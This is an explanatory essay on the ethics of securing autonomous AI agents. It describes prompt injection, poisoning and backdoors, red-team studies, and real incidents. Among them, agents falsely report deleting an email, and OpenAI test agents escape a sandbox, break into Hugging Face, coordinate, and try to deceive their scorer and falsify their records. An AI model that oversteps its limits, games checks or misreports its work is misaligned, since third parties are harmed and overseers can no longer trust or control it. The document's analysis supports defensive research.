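# The security of autonomous AI systems as an ethical issue: harm, trust and accountability

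## What does it mean for an autonomous AI system to be insecure?

An autonomous AI system is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little or no human direction at each step. Examples include self-driving cars and robots that find their own way around a warehouse. An AI agent is an autonomous AI system built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It acts through software tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that publishes technical standards and guidance, asked for outside advice on securing such agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes them as systems that plan and take actions in the real world and that can run with little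 or no human oversight.

Organisations have traditionally thought of security as protecting their own assets. In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen contrast this with the view of writers on AI ethics, who treat security mainly as an obligation that those who deploy a system owe to the people it affects. A pedestrian in the path of a hijacked car, for example, did not buy the car and had no say in how well its maker protected it.

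Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, calls a problem ethical only when we do not readily know what the right thing to do is. Using AI to steal is clearly wrong, so it does not raise an ethical question in this sense. The harder questions about security mostly concern people other than the thief: those who built the system, those who ran it knowing that it had weaknesses, and those who bore the risk without being asked.

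### Security and safety

NIST defines information security as the protection of information and information systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. Engineers call its three classical aims the CIA triad. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy it. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *CIA Triad* (2024) defines availability as "timely and reliable access to and use of information". Someone who copies a self-driving car's journey records breaches confidentiality, someone who alters its braking commands breaches integrity, and someone who locks the owner out breaches availability.

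The triad was designed for files and databases, and it covers a physical injury such as a broken leg only indirectly, as the result of a corrupted command. For systems that act, it is more useful to define security more widely, as the protection of a system and those it affects against deliberate misuse, intrusion and unauthorised action. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever its cause.

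An AI system can work well in every other respect and still be insecure, or be secure and still cause harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives an example of each. A self-driving car can be safe under normal conditions but open to remote hacking, and a medical AI system can protect its data from every intruder but harm patients because of built-in biases. Accidental failures and deliberate attacks also need different remedies, which the paper illustrates with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect accidental corruption. But a forger can change the message and compute a new checksum to match, so preventing forgery requires a code that nobody can compute without a secret key.

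Lin and colleagues propose distinguishing safety from security by intent, so that safety covers unintended harm and security covers deliberate attacks. They acknowledge that usage varies, and that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. Their distinction works well for noise, which is unintended, and for forgery, which is deliberate. It works less well for an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer with no attacker behind it. Lin and colleagues count misaligned objectives under safety, so the break-in would be a safety failure. NIST counts the same kind of behaviour as a security risk because it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's classification is better for ethical purposes, since the owner of the computer suffers the same intrusion whether or not there is an attacker.

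### Vulnerabilities and four kinds of attack

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to make a system do what it should not. What counts as one is less clear than usual with AI. Tuovinen and Halunen describe a user who gets around ChatGPT's safeguards to produce unethical content. One could call this a vulnerability, or argue that such use is part of the nature of a general-purpose tool and that the safeguards are just arbitrary limits on it. They also warn against treating every published vulnerability as a harm, since a researcher who shows that an attack is possible has hurt nobody, and press reports tend to dwell on the worst case.

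An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model misinterprets it, often so slightly that a person notices nothing wrong. Road signs are the standard example. In 2018 researchers made small physical changes to signs so that software misclassified them, though people could still read them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, mentions stop signs that models misclassified as speed-limit signs. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 test in which researchers altered a speed-limit sign and caused Tesla cars to speed up by 50 miles per hour. An attacker who knows a model's inner workings can calculate which small change to an image will make the model misclassify it. An attacker without that knowledge can look for one by submitting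 inputs and studying the outputs.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples. Researchers had shown this against spam filters by 2008. In one variant, the backdoor, the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular pattern that the attacker has taught it to respond to. Vassilev and colleagues report that such poisoning can survive later safety training. They add that an organisation may be unable to inspect a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) as it can often audit open-source software. A company could therefore run a poisoned model despite acting in good faith and taking reasonable care.

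Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, whereas ordinary programs can keep them apart. A sentence in a web page or an email can therefore work as a command. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile text. In an indirect injection, which matters more here, an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The outsider can put the text in a part of the document that people do not see, encode it, or use it to send the agent to a second page with more instructions. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that existing defences did not fully protect against such attacks, and that designers might do better to assume they will be possible wherever a model reads untrusted material.

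Autonomous systems run on computers, so attackers can break into them through ordinary software flaws, such as faulty login checks and errors in how programs handle memory, without using any technique specific to AI. In 2015 hackers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while someone was driving it, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. According to Neupane and colleagues, the car did not verify the origin of new software, so the hackers could reprogram a chip that passed instructions to the steering and brakes. A self-driving car has this kind of weakness in addition to the others.

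### An invoice with hidden instructions

Suppose a care home uses an AI agent to read its email, pay its invoices and order its residents' medicines. One morning an invoice arrives that looks like the usual one from the food supplier, but it contains hidden instructions in white text on a white background. They are to transfer the home's whole balance to a new account, forward all correspondence about residents to an outside address, and send the same invoice to everyone in the address book. Vassilev and colleagues describe forwarding mail and spreading by mail as possible attacks on a model built into an email program. If the agent complies, the home loses its money and the real supplier goes unpaid. Strangers can read about the residents' illnesses, and other care homes receive the invoice. The next medicine order fails for lack of funds, and a resident goes two days without her heart tablets.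 The thief wanted the money and may never learn that she exists. Was the home entitled to run the agent on these terms? Would a warning from the company that sold it have changed anything?

### Hijacking, unauthorised action and what autonomy adds

In the invoice case the system is hijacked, because an outsider makes it act against its user. Similar harm can happen without an outsider. Suppose the manager tells the agent to make sure the medicines arrive by Friday. The agent finds a password in an old email, uses it to enter the pharmacy's computer and moves the home's order ahead of other customers' orders. Nobody told it to break in. This is unauthorised action by the system, meaning action outside the limits its operators set, taken without an outside attacker.

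NIST recognises both routes. Its notice covers hostile inputs and poisoned data, deliberately backdoored models, and models that nobody has compromised but whose behaviour still threatens security. One cause of the last problem is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its goal in a way nobody wanted. On its website, NIST says that models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The difference matters in practice because a filter that caught every malicious invoice would not protect the pharmacy. It also matters morally because the pharmacy break-in, unlike a hijacking, may involve nobody who meant to do wrong.

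A dishonest invoice could also deceive a human clerk, but autonomy matters partly because of delegated access. The agent can empty the account only because the home gave it the power to make payments, and an outsider who controls its instructions can use that power without stealing a password. Autonomy also matters because of how agents work. The software sends a prompt to the model, runs the tool that the model's output selects, and returns the result to the model as part of the next prompt. This loop can repeat many times before anyone looks. A clerk who came across an order to forward every letter about the residents would probably ask somebody about it, but the loop includes such a check only if a designer has added one.

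Speed and scale also matter, though the case for this rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Software can make payments far faster than a clerk can, and a developer can supply the same agent to many customers, who then all share any weakness it has. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, draw on the experience of Perplexity, which says it runs agents for millions of users. They argue that agents upset three assumptions of earlier security work: that code and data stay separate, that the boundaries of authority are clear, and that a program's execution is predictable. Perplexity has a commercial interest in the subject, but it is not alone in its view. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among respondents to NIST that agents bring new threats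 and that the basic principles of computer security still apply once adapted.

Least privilege, one of those principles, is the rule that a system gets only the access its task needs. The care home could let the agent prepare payments but send money only to suppliers already on a list, and could keep the residents' medical correspondence in a mailbox the agent cannot open. The hidden text would still reach the model but could do much less. The rule also helps against unauthorised action, since an agent that cannot read old emails will not find the pharmacy's password in them. The drawback is that a new supplier has to wait until a person adds it to the list, and the home bought the agent to save that sort of work.

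### The parties and three kinds of responsibility

Five parties recur in cases like this. The attacker sends the invoice. The developer builds the model or the system. Several companies may share this role, with one training the language model and another connecting it to mailboxes and banks. The deployer, here the care home, puts the system to work. The user, here the manager, gives it tasks. Third parties are people or organisations that the system affects but that neither run it nor agreed to it. They include the resident, the unpaid supplier and, in the second story, the pharmacy's other customers. One person can have more than one of these roles. For example, a manager who owns the home is both deployer and user.

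Calling someone "responsible" for the missed tablets can mean at least three things. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for an outcome. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to others and bear the consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. All three often fall on the same person, but not always. The attacker, at an unknown address abroad, deserves blame but may never explain anything to anybody. The manager may owe the resident's family a full account even if she took every reasonable precaution. A court might order a company to pay even though nobody in it behaved badly. A system may also do harm when no human seems to meet the conditions for blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

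A person may also have a legal claim but be unable to enforce it. Müller, writing about privacy, notes that a claimant has to identify the responsible legal entity, prove the action, perhaps prove intent, find a court that accepts the case, and get the court to enforce its decision. The resident's family would first have to find out that an AI agent had ordered the tablets.

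## How have attackers turned autonomous systems against people?

Attacks on AI systems are hard to count because an attack enters the record only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack and reports it. The resident's family in the care-home story had the same difficulty. The record also mixes attacks that hurt someone with demonstrations, which researchers usually carry out on their own equipment or with the consent of the people involved.

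### A search of six databases in 2023

In November 2023 Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases for cases in which an attack on an AI system had done real harm. Four of the databases covered AI, and the other two, one American and one European, covered cybersecurity in general. A case had to meet four criteria:

- **Incident:** a reliable report described a real event.
- **Intrusion:** someone deliberately exploited a weakness. This excludes systems that fail by themselves, and it would also exclude an AI agent that breaks into other computers with no attacker behind it.
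- **Impact:** the event did demonstrable harm.
- **Intelligence:** the weakness lay in the AI component, and not in ordinary software around it.

Six cases met all four criteria. Another 27 fully met three and partly met the fourth, and most of these were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. Eight more might have qualified, but the databases had too little detail to decide.

Fraudsters got past the facial recognition that guarded a Chinese local government's tax system and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Trolls provoked Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, into posting hate speech. Other Twitter users hijacked a bot called remoteli.io by prompt injection. People slipped COVID-19 disinformation past Facebook's filters and a suicide video past TikTok's. Someone also replaced a component of PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models,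 with malicious code.

The PyTorch case fits the fourth criterion poorly because swapping a software component does not exploit how a model learns or interprets its input. The filters and the face-recognition gate contained AI, but they sorted images and posts rather than carrying out tasks. Only the two Twitter bots were close to being autonomous AI systems, and neither had access to anyone's money or medicines.

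Tuovinen and Halunen offered four explanations for the small number of cases. Such attacks may have been rare, victims may have kept quiet to protect their reputations, reports may have existed outside the six databases, or the keyword search may have missed entries that described an attack in other words. They assumed that all four played some part, and concluded that the real-world impact was probably still small compared with that of ordinary cybercrime, though it might grow quickly. The search found no relevant cases in the two general cybersecurity databases. They suggested this might be because security specialists did not yet recognise weaknesses in AI as vulnerabilities.

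### What the databases record in 2026

These totals are now out of date. The AI Incident Database, one of the six, held about 650 incidents when Tuovinen and Halunen wrote. It appears to have more than doubled since then, judging by the number of an entry for 4 May 2026, *Incident 1556*. But the database covers AI harms of every sort, so we can't tell from its growth how many of the new cases involved an attacker.

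The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a newer monitor that automatically collects and classifies news reports. It labels an event an incident if harm has occurred and has a separate category for hazards. The monitor partly addresses the problem of missed keywords, but it still misses attacks that no journalist has covered. AI also writes the monitor's explanations, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the information as its official view.

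Both databases record the same theft in May 2026. A user of the social network X reportedly got Grok, the company xAI's chatbot, to relay a coded message to Bankrbot, a program that trades cryptocurrency on instructions it receives through X. Bankrbot reportedly treated the message as an order and sent 3 billion DRB tokens, a cryptocurrency, to a wallet specified in it. The AI Incident Database values the tokens at about $200,000, while the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives both $150,000 to $200,000 and $155,000 to $180,000. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon afterwards, and linked funds were later "returned or converted".

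By the 2023 criteria, this is clearly an intrusion, and the weakness lay in the AI because the theft depended on how the two systems interpreted a message. The other two criteria are harder to apply. The AI Incident Database qualifies most of its account with "reportedly", and the final loss is uncertain if some of the money came back. Still, the case differs in an important way from the Twitter bots in the earlier search, because the hijacked system could spend money.

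### Vehicles and robots

None of the six cases that met all the criteria in 2023 involved a vehicle or a robot, but the partly and possibly relevant cases included attacks on autonomous vehicles and customer-service robots. Some of the robot attacks let outsiders spy through the robot's sensors, and others let them control its functions. Tuovinen and Halunen warn against drawing strong conclusions from the number of car cases, since cars get a lot of attention from researchers and journalists.

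The best-known examples on the road, the 2015 Jeep takeover and the altered speed-limit sign that made Tesla cars accelerate, were both demonstrations by researchers. The Jeep had a human driver, and a self-driving car depends even more on software. Unlike a worn brake pad, a software flaw is present in every car that runs the same software, and the Jeep takeover led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

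Attacks on physical systems could cause severe injuries, but few victims have been recorded. A lack of profit may be part of the reason. Tuovinen and Halunen suggest that criminals may not yet have found effective ways to make money from attacks specific to AI, and it is easier to see how a thief profits from a false invoice than from a crashed car. This explanation does not apply to attackers who want to injure someone.

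### Twenty researchers against six AI agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up a small office staffed by AI agents and invited other researchers to break it. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging accounts, a long-term memory and a computer's tools. Four of them used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner and an isolated virtual computer, where it could run any command and even rewrite its own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty researchers approached the agents by email and chat, some with ordinary requests and some with hostile ones.

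The team counted at least ten significant security breaches and described eleven cases in detail. One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that were unrelated to him. Another refused a direct request for its owner's Social Security number but later disclosed it to an outsider, along with bank and medical details. Ten emails with large attachments disabled an email server. An outsider set two agents talking to each other, and they continued for at least nine days at their owners' expense. In another case, an outsider planted rules in one agent's memory, and the agent passed them to a second agent without being asked.

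Some of the agents' reports were also false. A researcher asked one agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent disabled its owner's mail program and reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the online mailbox. An owner who relied on such reports would have no reason to look for a problem, and neither would anyone compiling an incident database.

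The agents also withstood many attacks. One refused to spread a malicious message to other agents, and another refused to alter stored emails. Two agents rejected an email from someone posing as their owner. Shapira and colleagues consider this last success less impressive than the agents' messages suggested, because the agents had checked the claim by asking the owner's chat account, one of the accounts the sender had said an impostor controlled.

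*Agents of Chaos* shows that such breaches can happen, but not how often. Its researchers did not try to measure a failure rate or record every unsuccessful attempt. They invented the owner's personal details, so no real bank account was at risk. They also gave the agents wider powers than a careful business would, and humans prompted most of what the agents did. Even so, several breaches took little more than a conversation, so people with no special technical skill could carry them out.

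### The hijacking of Cline's sorting agent

In the same month as the laboratory study, a hijacking affected real users. Cline, a company that makes an AI assistant for programmers, gives its account in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). In December 2025, Cline set up an AI agent, running on Claude, to sort the problem reports that people file on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent that read it could run commands.

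On 1 January 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan privately warned Cline that an outsider could hijack the agent through such a report and eventually reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Cline did not act on the warning until Khan made it public on 9 February, when it removed the agent within half an hour. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February somebody used the surviving credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which Cline replaced about eight hours later.

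The altered version installed OpenClaw on the computer of anyone who downloaded it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected may be lower, since one person can download a program more than once.

According to Cline, the intruder delivered no malicious code and nobody took user data. Cline has an interest in playing down the incident, but it also published its own mistakes in some detail, which makes its account more credible. Its statement that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk" is harder to accept, because OpenClaw on a personal computer can by default reach all the files and credentials stored there, as Shapira and colleagues point out. Several thousand downloads therefore delivered an AI agent with that kind of access to people who had not asked for it, and the same route could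 have delivered something much more harmful.

### Traps on websites

Other reports from 2026 describe attempts and preparations. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency. In August, Underhill (2026) described criminals developing tools for such attacks in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Hidden instructions on a live website are stronger evidence of danger than a laboratory test because somebody intended them to work on strangers, but they do not establish that any agent sent any cryptocurrency.

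Researchers, meanwhile, kept demonstrating attacks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. One target was Claude for Chrome, an agent that works inside a web browser.

Criminals have tried prompt injection, and so has at least one company. In December 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for data on the user's machine and for the agent's operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the prompts were part of the company's measures against abuse. A user whose agent answered would have given up private data without knowing it, as in any other injection, even though a company may well have good reason to check whether agents are abusing its service.

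### How often prompt injection succeeds

Testers measure the risk by planting hostile instructions in material that an agent reads and counting how often the agent follows them. The number of attempts matters because an attacker who fails can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred.

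If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 4.7%, that gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures are lower, especially the one for a hundred attempts. This suggests that attacks succeeded early in some scenarios and never succeeded in others, however often the testers tried.

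Results also depend on the agent's environment. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

The best models improved considerably during 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 and its competitors on a Gray Swan benchmark. Gray Swan later launched a public tracker, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report figures from it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the attacker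 had up to 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts | Results from | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | Anthropic | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | Anthropic | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | Anthropic | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | Anthropic | Schneier on Security |
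| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker | iAfrica |

The two sets of results may rest on different attacks, so they don't justify ranking Opus 5 above Gemini 4 Argon. The spread within the tracker is more informative. An organisation that builds an agent on the tracker's weakest model exposes people to about forty times as much risk as one that builds on the strongest, and those people will rarely know which model the agent runs on. iAfrica also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse than closed ones.

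Anthropic's models do best in the results Anthropic published, which is a reason to want independent tests. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model had the worst injection result, so there is no sign that Gray Swan favoured it. Before the tracker, buyers had little to compare. In spring 2026, according to a table in VentureBeat, Anthropic published injection results for agents in four kinds of setting, OpenAI for one, and Google for none.

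High scores on familiar tests can also mislead. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) said the company's latest models had "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, meaning the tests had become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. But on the benchmark Anthropic used, attacks still succeeded a fifth of the time against one OpenAI model from that summer.

Even a very low success rate leaves victims if enough agents read the same text. Anthropic reported that a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, a trap that 10,000 such agents encountered would hijack about 20 of them, if it were as strong as the attacks in the test. Resistance to outsiders also does not protect against a malicious user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test. However,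 in tests without the safeguards Anthropic applies in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated.

### Whether a complete fix is possible

Several developers and researchers doubt that anyone can eliminate prompt injection from AI systems as currently designed. In December 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Mick McNeil, head of the agent company Deliverance AI, told Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". Shapira and colleagues call injection a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug, because instructions and data share the same channel. Developers can train a model to treat suspicious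 text warily, which makes mistakes less likely but does not rule them out.

The best evidence on the other side is the result behind The Decoder's headline, that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios when Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent. This is a real achievement, but it doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, with one trial each, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attacks are also not a random sample, because attackers look for whatever the testers missed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate against Anthropic's browser agent as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

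Those who speak of a solution mean that attacks on the best models now rarely work, while the doubters mean that nobody can guarantee the next one will fail. Present evidence supports both claims, at least for the strongest models in the settings their developers have tested. A deployer deciding whether it is acceptable to expose other people to an agent therefore has to assume some risk that an attack will succeed.

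### Who bore the harm

The people harmed were often not the ones who had chosen the hijacked system. Cline ran the agent that sorted its problem reports, but the unwanted software ended up on its customers' computers. Those customers had chosen Cline's programming assistant, but they had no part in the decision to let another agent read messages from strangers and run commands. Facebook and TikTok users who saw the disinformation and the suicide video were in a similar position, because the companies had chosen the filters.

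It is hard to say whose money was stolen in the Grok theft. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* cites a post stating that Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and that whoever controls the account controls the wallet. The AI Incident Database lists holders of DRB tokens among those allegedly harmed. Many of them may never have used Grok or Bankrbot, but a sudden sale of 3 billion tokens could lower the value of their holdings.

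An agent with access to a mailbox can also expose anyone who has written to its owner. In *Agents of Chaos*, one of the emails that an agent disclosed contained a personal secret about somebody else. The researchers had planted it for the test, but real mailboxes contain many such emails, and their senders would have no way of knowing that an AI agent was reading them.

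## What happened when AI agents broke into other organisations in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets researchers and businesses share AI models and datasets. As with the care home's agent in the pharmacy story, there was no attacker behind the break-in. It is unusually well documented because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators all published accounts of it.

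### A test that reached a real company

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a specific flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI switched off safeguards that normally block such attacks. It relied instead on sandboxes, computer environments meant to be isolated from the internet, to contain the agents.

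According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the isolation failed and agents reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. They ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that process users' datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They copied four private collections of source code and gathered credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging. Less than 13 hours after running their first command, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

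One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and another uploaded an encrypted private archive to a public dataset in five pieces. An agent also altered a private source code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached the software that Hugging Face runs.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The 700 were among about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved.

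### Who noticed, and when

Press accounts give different dates for the attack on Hugging Face because the campaign began on 9 July but the agents did not break in until 11 July. Fortune (2026) dates the start to 9 July, while Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’* places the attack between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, including a preparatory stage on a computer environment that someone else had rented from Modal, a cloud company. According to OpenAI's log, the agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By these records, they were inside Hugging Face's systems for a little under two and a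 half days.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, using software in which a language model sorts security alerts. It shut the agents out on 13 July and reported the matter to law enforcement. It made the intrusion public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). At that point it knew that an autonomous system had attacked it, but not which model the system used or who was running it.

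On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems, where agents were also extending their access. While investigating this activity, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) made its role public the next day.

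OpenAI notified Hugging Face nine days after the break-in began, and a week after Hugging Face had contained the attack. An alert about OpenAI's own computers led it to discover what had happened, so it might have taken even longer if the agents had not touched those computers. Hugging Face has its own security staff and AI tools. A victim without them, such as the pharmacy, might not have learned of an attack until the developer got in touch.

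### What it cost Hugging Face and others

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution and brought in outside forensic specialists. The company says its staff worked around the clock. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that the company had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. That figure is less certain than the rebuilding itself, because Hugging Face's first notice doesn't include it.

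Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. OpenAI had switched off such safeguards for the attacking agents. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. It advised other organisations to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

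The damage to customers appears to have been small. In the timeline Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. They also read some technical records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

The agents also took control of the rented environment at Modal and used it as a base, though Modal says its own platform remained secure. They stored stolen material in a user's account at a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", and used login credentials belonging to several Hugging Face users, who had no part in the test.

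The number of other victims depends on what counts as a break-in. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) refers to four other services that OpenAI's agents hacked. OpenAI's report describes access to several outside services, but says the agents exploited weaknesses in only one besides Hugging Face. Elsewhere they used credentials already exposed online. The distinction matters to a service whose defences may have worked as designed, but less to the account's owner, because somebody else's software acted in their name either way.

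The list may be much longer. On 5 October, Antipov (2026) reported in *50 петабайт улик*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that more than a hundred organisations had received warnings and that more might follow. According to his headline, there are 50 petabytes of evidence, and OpenAI is spending half a million dollars a day to analyse it. A warning does not prove that an agent got in, so the warnings should not be counted as break-ins.

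Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to publish the full records of the agents' activity and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building defences. Delangue did not sue, and OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote.

### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. But Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the reasoning text that the models generated as they worked, found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored.

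By their account, agents began looking for ways to cheat when they were given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the flaw the agent is told to use. The developers did not intend this, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task, so they hardly needed an answer key.

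However, the agents did not simply submit the flags. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they took for granted in their reasoning that an automated scorer would examine the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore started several joint projects to deceive or alter the scorer. One of these led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked.

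Hundreds of agents broke into a company to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not have. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could have received a perfect score by submitting the flag it had computed.

If the agents had been searching only for the answers, developers could reduce the danger by keeping answers off the internet. But agents that search for any information about how they will be scored could target any organisation that might hold some.

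OpenAI's instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and stated that other approaches would fail, so this differs from ordinary specification gaming, where the wording of the task is at fault. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task and unethical. They joined in anyway, which Wijk and colleagues attribute to the agents expecting the shared research to be useful and generally tending to help other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

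Many agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified steps, all of which were apparently small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people, but a false record would mislead a human investigator just as well.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune. This fits the evidence that the agents altered little of what they could reach. But a company that finds an intruder in its systems has to replace its credentials and rebuild its machines whether or not the intruder meant any damage.

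### Warnings inside OpenAI from May onwards

The July attack followed two months of similar behaviour. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and it tried and failed to get internet access. On 13 May, another agent used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. On 26 May, agents used other people's credentials to create pages and a small program on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. Around 26 May, one of its internal teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.

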